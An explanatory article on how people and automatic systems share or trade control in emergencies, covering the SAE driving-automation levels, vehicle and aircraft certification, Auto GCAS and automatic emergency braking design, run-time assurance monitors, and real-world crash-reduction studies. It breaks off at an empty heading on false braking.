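# Shared human and automated control in emergencies, and how it is certified

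## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share control in an emergency?

Many machines now have automatic systems that act in an emergency, either alongside the operator or in the operator's place. Cars brake by themselves before a collision. Some fighter aircraft carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the aircraft away from the ground at the last moment. Reactors shut themselves down, and rescue robots steer around rubble while an operator picks the route. Designers must decide what the person and the machine each do in those seconds or minutes, and regulators must decide how much evidence to require before such a system goes into service. Much of the vocabulary for shared control comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on the remote control of undersea vehicles.

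An emergency is a situation in which an accident will follow unless someone or something acts within a short time. In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Avi Harel also requires that recovery be complicated, so his definition is narrower than the everyday one. The time to accident is the predicted time left before harm occurs if nothing changes. Harel estimates it by extending the present trend. For example, a system at 35 °C that warms by 2 °C a minute and becomes dangerous at 80 °C has 22.5 minutes left. The same calculation works for a car, using distance instead of temperature, but the time left is usually only seconds.

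### One stopped lorry, four arrangements

A car travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway covers 25 metres a second. If a lorry is standing in its lane 100 metres ahead, the time to accident is four seconds, and braking must start sooner than that to prevent the crash.

In the simplest arrangement, the car only warns the driver. A radar or camera detects the lorry and a buzzer sounds, but the driver has to look up, understand and brake. The driver keeps all the authority, which is the power to decide which command the machine finally carries out. The driver's reaction time still delays braking, and a reaction of 1.5 seconds uses up more than a third of the time available. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) does not count a warning as shared control, because the driver still makes the decision and carries it out.

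Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the vehicle when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. The driver regains control once the car has stopped. This is traded control, in which person and machine take turns and only one is in control at a time. In this variant, the system switches itself on and overrides the driver, meaning that its command replaces the driver's. In many cars, the driver can also override the system by pressing hard on the accelerator, which cancels the automatic braking. In some airliners, the machine overrides the pilot through envelope protection, a set of flight-control limits that keep the aircraft within safe speeds, angles and loads. The pilot's command takes effect only as far as those limits allow.

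Now suppose the car had been driving itself while the person in the driver's seat read e-mail. A stopped lorry in plain view should then be routine. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, defines responding to a sudden hazard as part of an automated system's normal operation. A harder case is a lorry that has shed its load, with police directing traffic around it, which puts the automation at the limit of what its designers planned for. The car issues a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control. A handover is the transfer of control from one party to the other, and the time budget is the time between the request and the moment by which control must have passed.

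A handover is also traded control, but from machine to person. A request that gives the person ten seconds to take over is no use when the vehicle is four seconds from the lorry. The system must either detect the difficulty much earlier or have a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which it performs to reach a safe state if nobody takes over. For a car, this usually means slowing to a stop.

In the last arrangement, both parties steer. A motor turns the steering wheel towards the free lane while the driver's hands are on it, and the driver feels the push and can follow it, add to it or resist. This is shared control, because person and machine act on the same task at the same moment. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) explains that who has final authority depends partly on the hardware. Where a mechanical linkage joins the steering wheel to the road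 wheels, a driver who applies enough force has final authority. Where only an electrical signal joins them, the machine can have it, because the controller can alter the driver's input before it reaches the road wheels.

For that second kind of steering, engineers often write the blend as

u = λuₐ + (1 − λ)u_d, with λ between 0 and 1,

where uₐ is the automation's command, u_d the driver's, u the command that reaches the vehicle, and λ the machine's share of authority. If the driver steers 2 degrees to the left, the automation steers 10 degrees to the left and λ is 0.75, the vehicle receives 8 degrees. Traded control amounts to a jump between λ = 0 and λ = 1. Shared control uses the values in between, and a designer can let λ rise as the time to accident falls.

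In 2018, David Abbink and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which adds that the person and the machine must each be able to do the task alone under the right conditions. Anti-lock brakes don't meet this definition because no driver can pump each brake that fast. The computers that hold an unstable military aircraft steady don't meet it either. They work at the same time as the pilot, but the aircraft cannot fly if they fail.

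Before the lorry came into view, the driver may have been in a different arrangement, called supervisory control. With cruise control and lane centring switched on, the machine acts while the person monitors it and can intervene. Airline crews and plant operators spend much of their working time this way. Supervisory control matters in emergencies because it determines what the person was doing, and how much they knew, when the emergency began.

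Researchers use these terms loosely. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a person. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) swaps the definitions of shared and traded control. SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" on its own to describe the roles of driver and automation, because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. For example, saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority. It helps to distinguish who is performing the task now from whose command takes effect if the person's and the machine's commands differ.

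### What each does well, and the dilemma

The machine's advantage in front of the lorry is mostly that it reacts faster, because a driver may have to look up from a phone or may freeze. Marcano and colleagues also say that automated vehicles have a better field of view than drivers, but that drivers are better at predicting how a situation will develop.

People do better than machines where the meaning of a scene matters more than its geometry. In an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A person looking through its cameras recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In 2022 de Winter and colleagues wrote that computer vision could not yet interpret the social cues of pedestrians and cyclists. Such statements go out of date quickly. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*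 states that the presence of emergency vehicles on the road requires full human control, but driverless taxis already operate around emergency vehicles without it.

Someone who drives well on an ordinary day may drive worse in an emergency. Harel argues that people under stress fall back on their training, which suits normal operation. Designers keep a human operator because automation cannot cope with unexpected events, but a stressed operator also copes worst with those events. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, when the usual approach left that operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

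The effect of supervising automation on people's awareness and skill is less certain than it is sometimes presented as being in this literature. De Winter and colleagues list loss of both among the pitfalls of automation, but they call the experimental evidence for lost skill scarce. They also report studies in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness of the road, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive.

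The machine is faster, but the person may understand situations its designers never planned for. Harel calls the question of which should lead in an emergency the "helm dilemma." He would let the automation override the person only when the time to accident has become too short. He arrives at the dilemma by comparing a few famous accidents. In some, the machine seems to be at fault for taking the lead, and in others, the people who had the lead seem to be at fault. These cases show that both kinds of failure happen, but not how often, because his sample includes only disasters.

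The machine's speed is also less useful if it is wrong about whether there is an emergency. A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention that the situation did not call for, such as braking hard for a shadow with another car close behind. Giving the machine authority early enough to be useful causes more nuisance activations, but waiting until the emergency is certain leaves less time to act. Much of the disagreement about the machine's authority is about how reliably it can distinguish real emergencies from false ones, which varies a great deal between, say, detecting the ground in front of an aircraft and detecting a pedestrian at a kerb.

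### The levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts car automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to whether the person or the system drives and which of them responds when the automation cannot continue. Three of these levels matter most in an emergency.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and the driver must act in an emergency without waiting for a signal. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within the conditions its maker designed it for, including responding to sudden hazards. The person need not watch the road but must take over promptly after a takeover request, or after an evident failure such as a burst tyre. SAE International describes a Level 3 system as able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Some Level 3 cars can also stop safely by themselves, but the definition does not require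 it. At Level 4 nobody on board has to act, because the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself.

Authority changes between Levels 3 and 4 as well. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand over the driving as soon as the person wants to take over. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, for instance in a tight bend, until the person has a proper grip on the steering.

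Automatic emergency braking (AEB) falls outside the driving automation levels because it intervenes only briefly. A Level 0 car can therefore override its driver, so knowing a car's level is not enough to determine whose command takes effect.

The levels also describe intended roles, so a person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the one who must respond to the request. SAE International says that no set of tests can conclusively verify a system's level, and that the level expresses the maker's design intention. Regulators still base rules on the levels. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), one United Nations regulation covers advanced Level 2 systems and leaves responsibility with the driver, while another covers Level 3 motorway systems, for which the maker is liable. A maker's description of its own product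 therefore helps determine which rules the product has to meet.

### How a product gets approved

In Europe, Japan and many other places that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority must approve a new car model before it can be sold, which is called type approval. The maker submits an example, a testing body runs the prescribed tests, and the approval covers every car of that type. The maker must also show that the cars leaving the factory match the example.

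The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that a car meets federal safety standards and starts selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys and tests cars, and can order a recall. If no federal standard covers a feature, there is no federal check before sale, although the agency can still act against a dangerous defect. S&P Global notes, for example, that the United States never formally prohibited hands-free driving.

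Airworthiness certification resembles type approval but goes further. The aviation authority examines the design while the manufacturer is still developing it and issues a type certificate. It separately approves the factory, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The authority can also order changes to aircraft already in service. It has a say in how pilots train, while a car regulator has very little in how drivers do, and this makes it easier to certify a system that depends on the person responding in a particular way.

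A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, and the regulator checks it for flaws. Britain's nuclear regulator largely uses this method. It suits one-off installations, which can't be crash-tested, and it shifts the job of identifying dangers to the company. Its weakness is that it misses dangers that neither the company nor the regulator has thought of.

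These procedures rest on laws and regulations, technical standards, and industry guidance, which people often confuse. A law or regulation binds whoever it addresses. A technical standard records what a committee of experts has agreed, and it binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. SAE International, for example, says its taxonomy "imposes no requirements". Industry guidance is likewise not binding on its own, including what the consortium AVSC (2026) has issued on training people who assist driverless vehicles remotely.

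Some rules called standards are legally binding, including America's federal motor vehicle safety standards. China has approved a national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Motorpage's Russian car-news report *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*, the standard sets mandatory duties for makers, and outside certification bodies check compliance through track, road and virtual tests.

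A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts as showing that a rule is met. For example, European and American rules for large airliners require that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". The rules leave the method of proof to separate guidance, which interprets the phrase as roughly one such failure in a billion flight hours and describes analyses that the authority will accept. A manufacturer may propose another method but must persuade the authority to accept it.

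With shared or traded control, the hard part of any such proof is accounting for the person. Carmakers rate the hazards of a malfunction partly by its controllability, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid harm. If nearly every driver can hold the wheel against a steering motor that pulls the wrong way, the maker may build that motor to a less demanding standard than one that drivers cannot resist. The evidence therefore includes an assumption about human reactions as well as measurements of the machine.

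## How does an automatic system decide when to take over?

Most systems that take over in an emergency follow the same steps. Sensors measure the machine's position and motion, and software predicts where it will be over the next few seconds. The software then checks whether an escape manoeuvre, such as full braking or a hard pull-up, would still work if it began now. The person keeps control as long as the manoeuvre would still work. Just before it would be too late, the system carries out the manoeuvre, and it gives control back when the danger has passed.

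The decision depends on how much time is left to start a recovery that would work, which is shorter than the time to the accident. An aircraft in a dive might be five seconds from the ground but have only two seconds left to start a pull-up that would clear it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call those two seconds the time available. It reaches zero when a pull-up started at that moment would just touch the ground.

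Waiting to take over gives the person a chance to act first. It also makes the prediction more reliable, because the software doesn't have to look as far ahead. But a system that waits until almost the last moment has little margin for a slow actuator or an error in its estimate of its own position.

### Auto GCAS, step by step

Auto GCAS is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which often happens when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) attribute a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over the previous forty years to such accidents. They worked on the system at the manufacturer Lockheed Martin and at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The Air Force began fitting it to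 F-16s in 2014, and according to AFRL, the F-35 received it in 2019.

An experimental version in the mid-1980s used a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect hills ahead. In 1992 engineers replaced it with a digital terrain map. The pilot loads the map before take-off, and satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on it. The software can then look up the terrain several miles away in any direction without a sensor pointing there. But the system depends on the map and the aircraft's position being accurate.

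Next, the software selects the relevant part of the map, a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft. When the aircraft turns, the fan bends in the same direction. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which produces a two-dimensional outline of the terrain ahead. This simplification is cautious because a peak at the edge of a strip is treated as if it were directly in the aircraft's path.

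The software then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, rather than the path it is on now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The software continually updates this prediction and lays the predicted path over the terrain outline, with a safety buffer. According to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012), the autopilot starts the recovery the instant the two lines touch.

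The trigger is a predicted path rather than a fixed height because an aircraft needs more height to recover from a steeper dive. As a rough example, an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second that needs one second to roll level and then pulls up with a net acceleration of about 4 g loses about 240 metres before levelling out from a 30-degree dive, and about 680 metres from a 60-degree dive. A system that always intervened at 300 metres would interrupt the shallower dive too early and fail to save the aircraft in the steeper one. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-22 programme nevertheless adopted the automatic recovery with a simple preset altitude and left out the terrain scan.

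During the recovery the system can cancel the pilot's stick movements, but the pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time. The pilot can also add to the manoeuvre. The first pilot Auto GCAS saved was conscious and pulled 7 g, so the aircraft recovered at a higher altitude than it would have with the automatic 5 g. A pilot who is awake but disoriented can start the recovery manually.

The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. This condition doesn't take the pilot's state into account, so the system can hand the aircraft back to someone who is still unconscious. If the aircraft then starts to descend again, the system has to take over again.

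A fighter climbs so well that it can rely on a single escape manoeuvre. Slower aircraft often can't outclimb a mountain, but they can turn tightly. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes open-source software that gives such aircraft at least three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. Under a popular rule described by Hobbs and colleagues, a system with several escapes waits until only one still works, then flies it. The extra options let the system wait longer, so it interrupts the pilot less often.

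### Why preventing the crash ranked last

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. The system therefore goes inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

The rule against doing harm deals mainly with faults. If the navigation system fails, the software could get a false reading of which way is up, roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Monitors therefore check the components Auto GCAS relies on and block the recovery if one fails. The system is also inactive during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and during landing, so it does not protect a pilot who becomes disoriented on final approach.

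Auto GCAS puts avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft because warnings had long failed to reduce accidents. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at AFRL, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had added six different warning systems to the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. A warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to understand it and move the stick. At that point a competent pilot is often already planning to pull up, so pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched them off. Warnings also can't help a pilot who has passed out. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and both "altitude" and "pull up" sounded in his cockpit before Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft.

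Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, state that preventing nuisance warnings has priority over recovering the aircraft. This makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and it protects nobody while it is off. A pilot who took part in research on the system said that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to do so. He was guessing about his colleagues, not reporting a measured rate, but his guess fitted what had happened with the warnings.

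In 1995, researchers ran flight tests to find out what pilots would regard as a nuisance. Pilots flew towards the ground at many combinations of speed, dive angle and bank angle, and began a hard recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The tests led to a limit of 1.5 seconds. If less time than that is available when the system acts, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation doesn't count as a nuisance.

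Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this interval the nuisance budget. Burns gave the trigger as between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds, well inside it. Acting this late keeps pilots content, and it also makes a pilot's failure to pull up strong evidence that the pilot doesn't know the ground is there.

Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because of its record of avoiding false alarms. They also valued a manoeuvre that matched their training, and a pair of arrowheads on the head-up display that move together as an activation approaches. The sample is small, and test pilots are unusually well informed about the equipment they fly. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use the arrowheads to judge how much closer to the ground they can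 go.

The ranking appears to have reduced protection only slightly. The designers aimed to prevent 98% of the types of accident in the historical record, and the system has since saved pilots' lives. It helped that hills do not move, their locations are mapped, and the pilot and the system would avoid them in much the same way.

### Braking for a stopped car

On the road, the last of those conditions often fails. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

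v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

At 20 metres a second, the car would reach the obstacle from 25 metres away in 1.25 seconds. An automatic system with no delay could wait until the car is that close and still avoid the crash.

A warning must come much earlier. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 30 metres before the brakes come on, so the warning has to sound at 55 metres, or 2.75 seconds before impact. An attentive driver who intends to brake firmly at 4 m/s² can safely wait until 50 metres to start braking, so the warning may sound a quarter of a second before the driver would have braked safely anyway.

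Drivers can also steer. If the lane beside is free and the car can accelerate sideways at 7 m/s², moving over by 2 metres takes

√(2 × 2 / 7) ≈ 0.76 seconds,

during which the car travels about 15 metres. The swerve therefore remains possible after it is too late to stop. The table gives the last possible moment for each action, at 20 metres a second and at motorway speed.

| Last moment to… | At 20 m/s (72 km/h) | At 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
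|---|---|---|
| warn a driver who needs 1.5 s | 55 m, 2.75 s | 101 m, 3.4 s |
| brake to a stop | 25 m, 1.25 s | 56 m, 1.9 s |
| swerve 2 m sideways | 15 m, 0.76 s | 23 m, 0.76 s |

A system that brakes at 25 metres can therefore interrupt a driver who has seen the obstacle and means to steer round it about half a second later. The driver experiences this as a nuisance activation, although the system's calculation was correct. If the system waits until the swerve is impossible too, it starts braking at 15 metres and hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The designer has to choose between annoying some drivers who would have avoided the obstacle themselves and failing to stop in time for others who would not.

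The time needed to brake grows with speed but the time needed to swerve does not, so the conflict gets worse on faster roads. With these figures, it disappears below about 12 metres a second (44 km/h), where the last chance to brake comes after the last chance to swerve. The calculation also overstates how late a driver can swerve. Tyres take time to build up sideways force, and after 0.76 seconds the car is moving sideways at more than 5 metres a second and still has to straighten. A real driver would have to begin earlier, so the gap is narrower than calculated, but it remains at high speed.

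A designer can reduce conflict between the driver and the automatic braking by cancelling the braking when the driver turns the wheel sharply. The system then has to distinguish a deliberate swerve from a startled jerk of the wheel, which is harder than determining whether the car can stop.

### Why rare emergencies make false alarms common

Even an accurate system can be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets one real emergency every 200,000 km and that its automatic braking system brakes needlessly once every 100,000 km. Over 200,000 km, assuming the system catches the real emergency, it brakes three times, and two of those are false alarms.

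The false activations outnumber the real ones because emergencies are rare and the system has so many ordinary moments in which to make a mistake. At 20 metres a second, 100,000 km takes about 1,390 hours. If the software decides ten times a second whether to brake, it makes 50 million decisions in that distance and brakes by mistake only once. For nine activations in ten to be real, the system could misfire only once every 1.8 million km.

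Proposed targets for small civil aircraft show the same effect. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), suggests a goal of one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours in cruise over mountains. It also quotes an FAA estimate of about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours for light single-engine aircraft in restricted visibility. Even if all those accidents were ground collisions that such a system could prevent, one that only just met the goal would produce ten nuisance activations for each real one. The two rates describe different flying conditions, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

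Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. A lift door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to ensure that it never closes on a person. A false fly-up can ruin a combat mission, so the designers of Auto GCAS accepted very few. Automatic braking falls between the two, because the harm from a false activation depends on how close the car behind is. The frequency of false activations matters as well as their proportion. In the invented example, a driver who covers 15,000 km a year would experience a false activation about once in seven years and a real emergency about once in thirteen.

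### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a main controller's commands while the machine is running and replaces them when they would lead to danger. The main controller can be a neural network, some other complicated program or a person, and in Auto GCAS it is the pilot. In the version called the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches completely from the main controller to a backup, which in Auto GCAS flies the roll and pull-up.

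The method depends on a careful definition of "safe". A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed, but nothing can now prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states in which no harm has yet occurred from a smaller group that they call the safe set. A state belongs to the safe set S only if the backup can avoid harm from there and will keep the machine inside S while it does so. For the braking car, with d the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the braking deceleration, S contains every state in which

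d ≥ v² / 2a.

Let x be the machine's present state, u_main the command that the main controller proposes and u_backup the backup's command. Let F(x, u) be the state that the model predicts one time step later if the machine carries out command u. The switching rule is then

u = u_main if F(x, u_main) is in S, and u = u_backup otherwise.

Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the car is 27.5 metres from the obstacle, still travelling at 20 metres a second. One step later it would be 25.5 metres away, which is more than the 25 it needs to stop, so the driver keeps control. At the next check, the car is 25.5 metres away and would be 23.5 metres away one step later, so the system brakes at once. The car stops half a metre from the obstacle.

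This can be proved by checking both cases. Suppose the machine starts in S. If the proposed command passes the check, the next state is in S, because the monitor tests exactly that. If the command fails, the backup acts and, by the definition of S, keeps the machine in S. The machine therefore never leaves S, whatever the main controller proposes.

For many machines, such as an aircraft over mountains, nobody can write S as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state and check that the whole path avoids harm and ends somewhere safe, such as standing still or circling above the terrain. Auto GCAS uses a simulated recovery in this way. The backup does not have to be reliable, provided the monitor checks each new escape path and keeps the last one that passed. A longer simulation gives the main controller more freedom, but it also gives errors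 in the model and the measurements more time to grow.

The designer also needs a rule for giving control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the main controller's command passes the check, a driver who keeps a foot on the accelerator could feel the brakes grab and release repeatedly. What Hobbs and colleagues call a latched system instead keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear flight path in Auto GCAS or a human operator's approval in some other systems.

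This approach appeals to regulators because engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup rather than everything the main controller might do. They can also update the main controller without repeating that work. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term route to certifying autonomous aircraft, but they do not think it justifies installing a main controller that nobody trusts.

The proof holds for the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumes 8 m/s² brakes too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h. If the designer assumes 5 m/s² in all weathers, the car brakes three-quarters of a second earlier than necessary on every dry road. Measuring the road surface more accurately would help more than either assumption.

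Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this excess caution. They do the heavy computation in advance, calculating separate safe regions for different operating conditions. While the machine is running, the monitor builds the region that fits the current conditions. The system can also switch between several backups. They tested it in simulation and on a real wheeled robot that followed a path under a controller trained by imitation. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Following a path is much simpler than driving in traffic, but the result shows that a less cautious monitor need not be slow.

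Other designs avoid the abrupt switch. A safety filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the main controller proposed, so it might brake gently where Simplex would brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues say such filters make smooth corrections, while Jäger and colleagues warn that they can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set and wear out the actuators. Another option is to blend the main and backup commands, as in shared steering. Jäger and colleagues consider this hard to certify, partly because two safe commands can cancel each other out. For example, if the driver steers left round an obstacle and the backup steers right, averaging the two sends the car straight into it.

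Two emergencies at once are harder to handle. Pulling a fighter up to avoid the ground, for example, could send it into another aircraft. One solution is a single system that considers both dangers before it chooses a manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues expect this to perform better but to cost much more and take longer to develop. The alternative is to use a separate monitor for each danger and respond to the most critical one first. This is easier to verify piece by piece, but a drone that climbs to avoid the ground may then enter airspace it was supposed to stay out of.

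## Do systems that take over prevent accidents?

Nobody can observe an accident that a system prevented, so researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. This is easiest for automatic emergency braking (AEB), because millions of cars with it share the roads with millions without it. Auto GCAS and Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands a small aircraft when its pilot can't, act far less often, so the evidence for them is mostly individual events. In each case, someone must judge whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed.

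### Rear-end crashes

Some of the largest studies of automatic emergency braking (AEB) come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which eleven carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the partnership and analyzes the data. For *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine of the carmakers listed the systems they had built into 98 million passenger vehicles. MITRE matched these vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of them had been in crashes.

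Police reports don't record how far a car travels in a year, and a car that covers twice the distance will have roughly twice as many crashes. PARTS dealt with this by using a control crash, which is a type of crash that the system should not affect. AEB should make a car less likely to run into the vehicle ahead, but it should make little difference to how often another vehicle runs into the back of the car. The second number therefore shows roughly how much time the car spends in traffic. The estimated reduction is

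1 − (A₁ / B₁) / (A₀ / B₀),

where A is the number of crashes into the vehicle ahead, B the number of control crashes, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without AEB. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it do so 50 times. The estimated reduction is 50%.

PARTS then adjusted for recorded differences such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and vehicle type. It found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among vehicles with AEB (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

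An earlier PARTS study of model years 2015–2020 also found 49%, according to USDOT's *Large-Scale Analysis Using Data from 13 States* (2023). The newer study extended the older data, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent studies would give. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, instead counted how often pickups ran into other vehicles per registered vehicle per year, in 25 states from 2017 to 2020. The rate was 43% lower for pickups with AEB, according to F&I Magazine, a trade publication. This method doesn't need a control crash, but it doesn't account for how far each pickup travelled.

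PARTS found that AEB's effectiveness rose by about 4% for every 1,000-pound (450 kg) decrease in a vehicle's rated loaded weight, possibly because heavier vehicles need more distance to stop. AEB was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry, but those samples were small.

Models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also showed a smaller reduction in crashes on the road. In one of those tests, a car travelling at 45 mph comes up behind a vehicle doing 20 mph and has to brake without the driver's help. This suggests that the tests measure something useful. But models with no test results showed a larger reduction than the average for automatic emergency braking, and PARTS advises caution about that group because it doesn't know why the results were missing.

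### Injuries, pedestrians and darkness

Later in the year, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) grouped crashes from the same data by severity. The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The pedestrian figures also cover cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, and exclude crashes where police recorded no injury.

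| Crash and system | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead: AEB | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Hitting a pedestrian: pedestrian AEB | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |
| Leaving the road: lane warning, keeping and centring | 4.4% (1.3–7.4) | 10.6% (4.9–15.9) | 12% (0.9–21.2) |

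AEB can reduce injuries even when it fails to prevent the collision, because a crash at lower speed may hurt nobody. This may be why the reduction is larger for moderate injuries than for all crashes. The study's count of injury crashes falls by one whether AEB prevents the crash or only the injuries, so the count doesn't show which happened.

The reduction is smaller for crashes that cause deaths or serious injuries. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB's designers did not plan for. But police reports contain little information about how fast cars were travelling, so PARTS could compare only speed limits. AEB's effect varied with the speed limit across all crashes, but PARTS detected no such variation among crashes with injuries. AEB's performance at high speed therefore remains poorly measured. There were also too few deaths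 to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone.

AEB prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in the dark than in daylight, and it was also less effective in bad weather and on wet roads. PARTS found no such difference between day and night for pedestrian AEB. But the pedestrian estimate is based on only 4,173 crashes among vehicles with the system, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

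The benefit is probably much smaller for pedestrians because they may step into the road when the car is already too close to stop, whereas a driver can usually see a slower vehicle ahead for several seconds. Some of the older systems may also have had trouble recognising cyclists or scooter riders. The estimates were higher for vehicles from 2020 onwards, but too uncertain to show that the systems had improved.

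PARTS could compare warnings with interventions only for lane systems. Vehicles that only warned the driver about leaving the lane had 2% fewer road-departure crashes, which could be chance, while those that also steered had 4% to 5% fewer. The difference is small but consistent with experience of warnings in the F-16.

### Differences between the cars and their drivers

Cars with AEB are newer than cars without it, and different people drive them. The pedestrian figures in the January study show how much this can matter. Vehicles with pedestrian AEB had 4,168 crashes with pedestrians and 290,485 control crashes, or about 1.4 pedestrian crashes per 100 control crashes. Vehicles without it had 12,883 and 660,072, or about 2.0 per 100. Comparing these rates directly gives a 26% reduction, but PARTS's estimate after adjustment was 9%, so most of the apparent benefit came from something other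 than AEB.

The adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. If cautious people are more likely to pay for extra safety equipment, some of their caution will still look like an effect of the equipment. This is unlikely to explain a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes, but it could explain a fair part of a 9% reduction in pedestrian crashes.

The estimates for the newest cars also depend on an assumption, because by 2020 PARTS had few new vehicles without AEB to use for comparison. Newer cars tend to crash less even without AEB, so PARTS measured that trend among vehicles without it from 2015 to 2019 and assumed it continued. If it didn't, the apparent improvement from 46% to 52% is partly wrong.

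The PARTS data also showed only whether a car left the factory with the system, not whether the driver had switched it off. This is arguably the right measure for a regulator deciding whether to require AEB, because some drivers will always switch it off. The benefit is probably larger than measured for drivers who leave it on, and the difference could be greatest for lane systems, which drivers use less than other assistance features.

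Drivers who trust the brakes may also change their behaviour, for example by following more closely or looking at a phone more often. The 49% already accounts for any extra rear-end crashes this causes, because it compares crashes that actually happened. But a driver looking at a phone might also run a red light, and a study of rear-end crashes would miss that. PARTS had no data on driving style.

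### False braking

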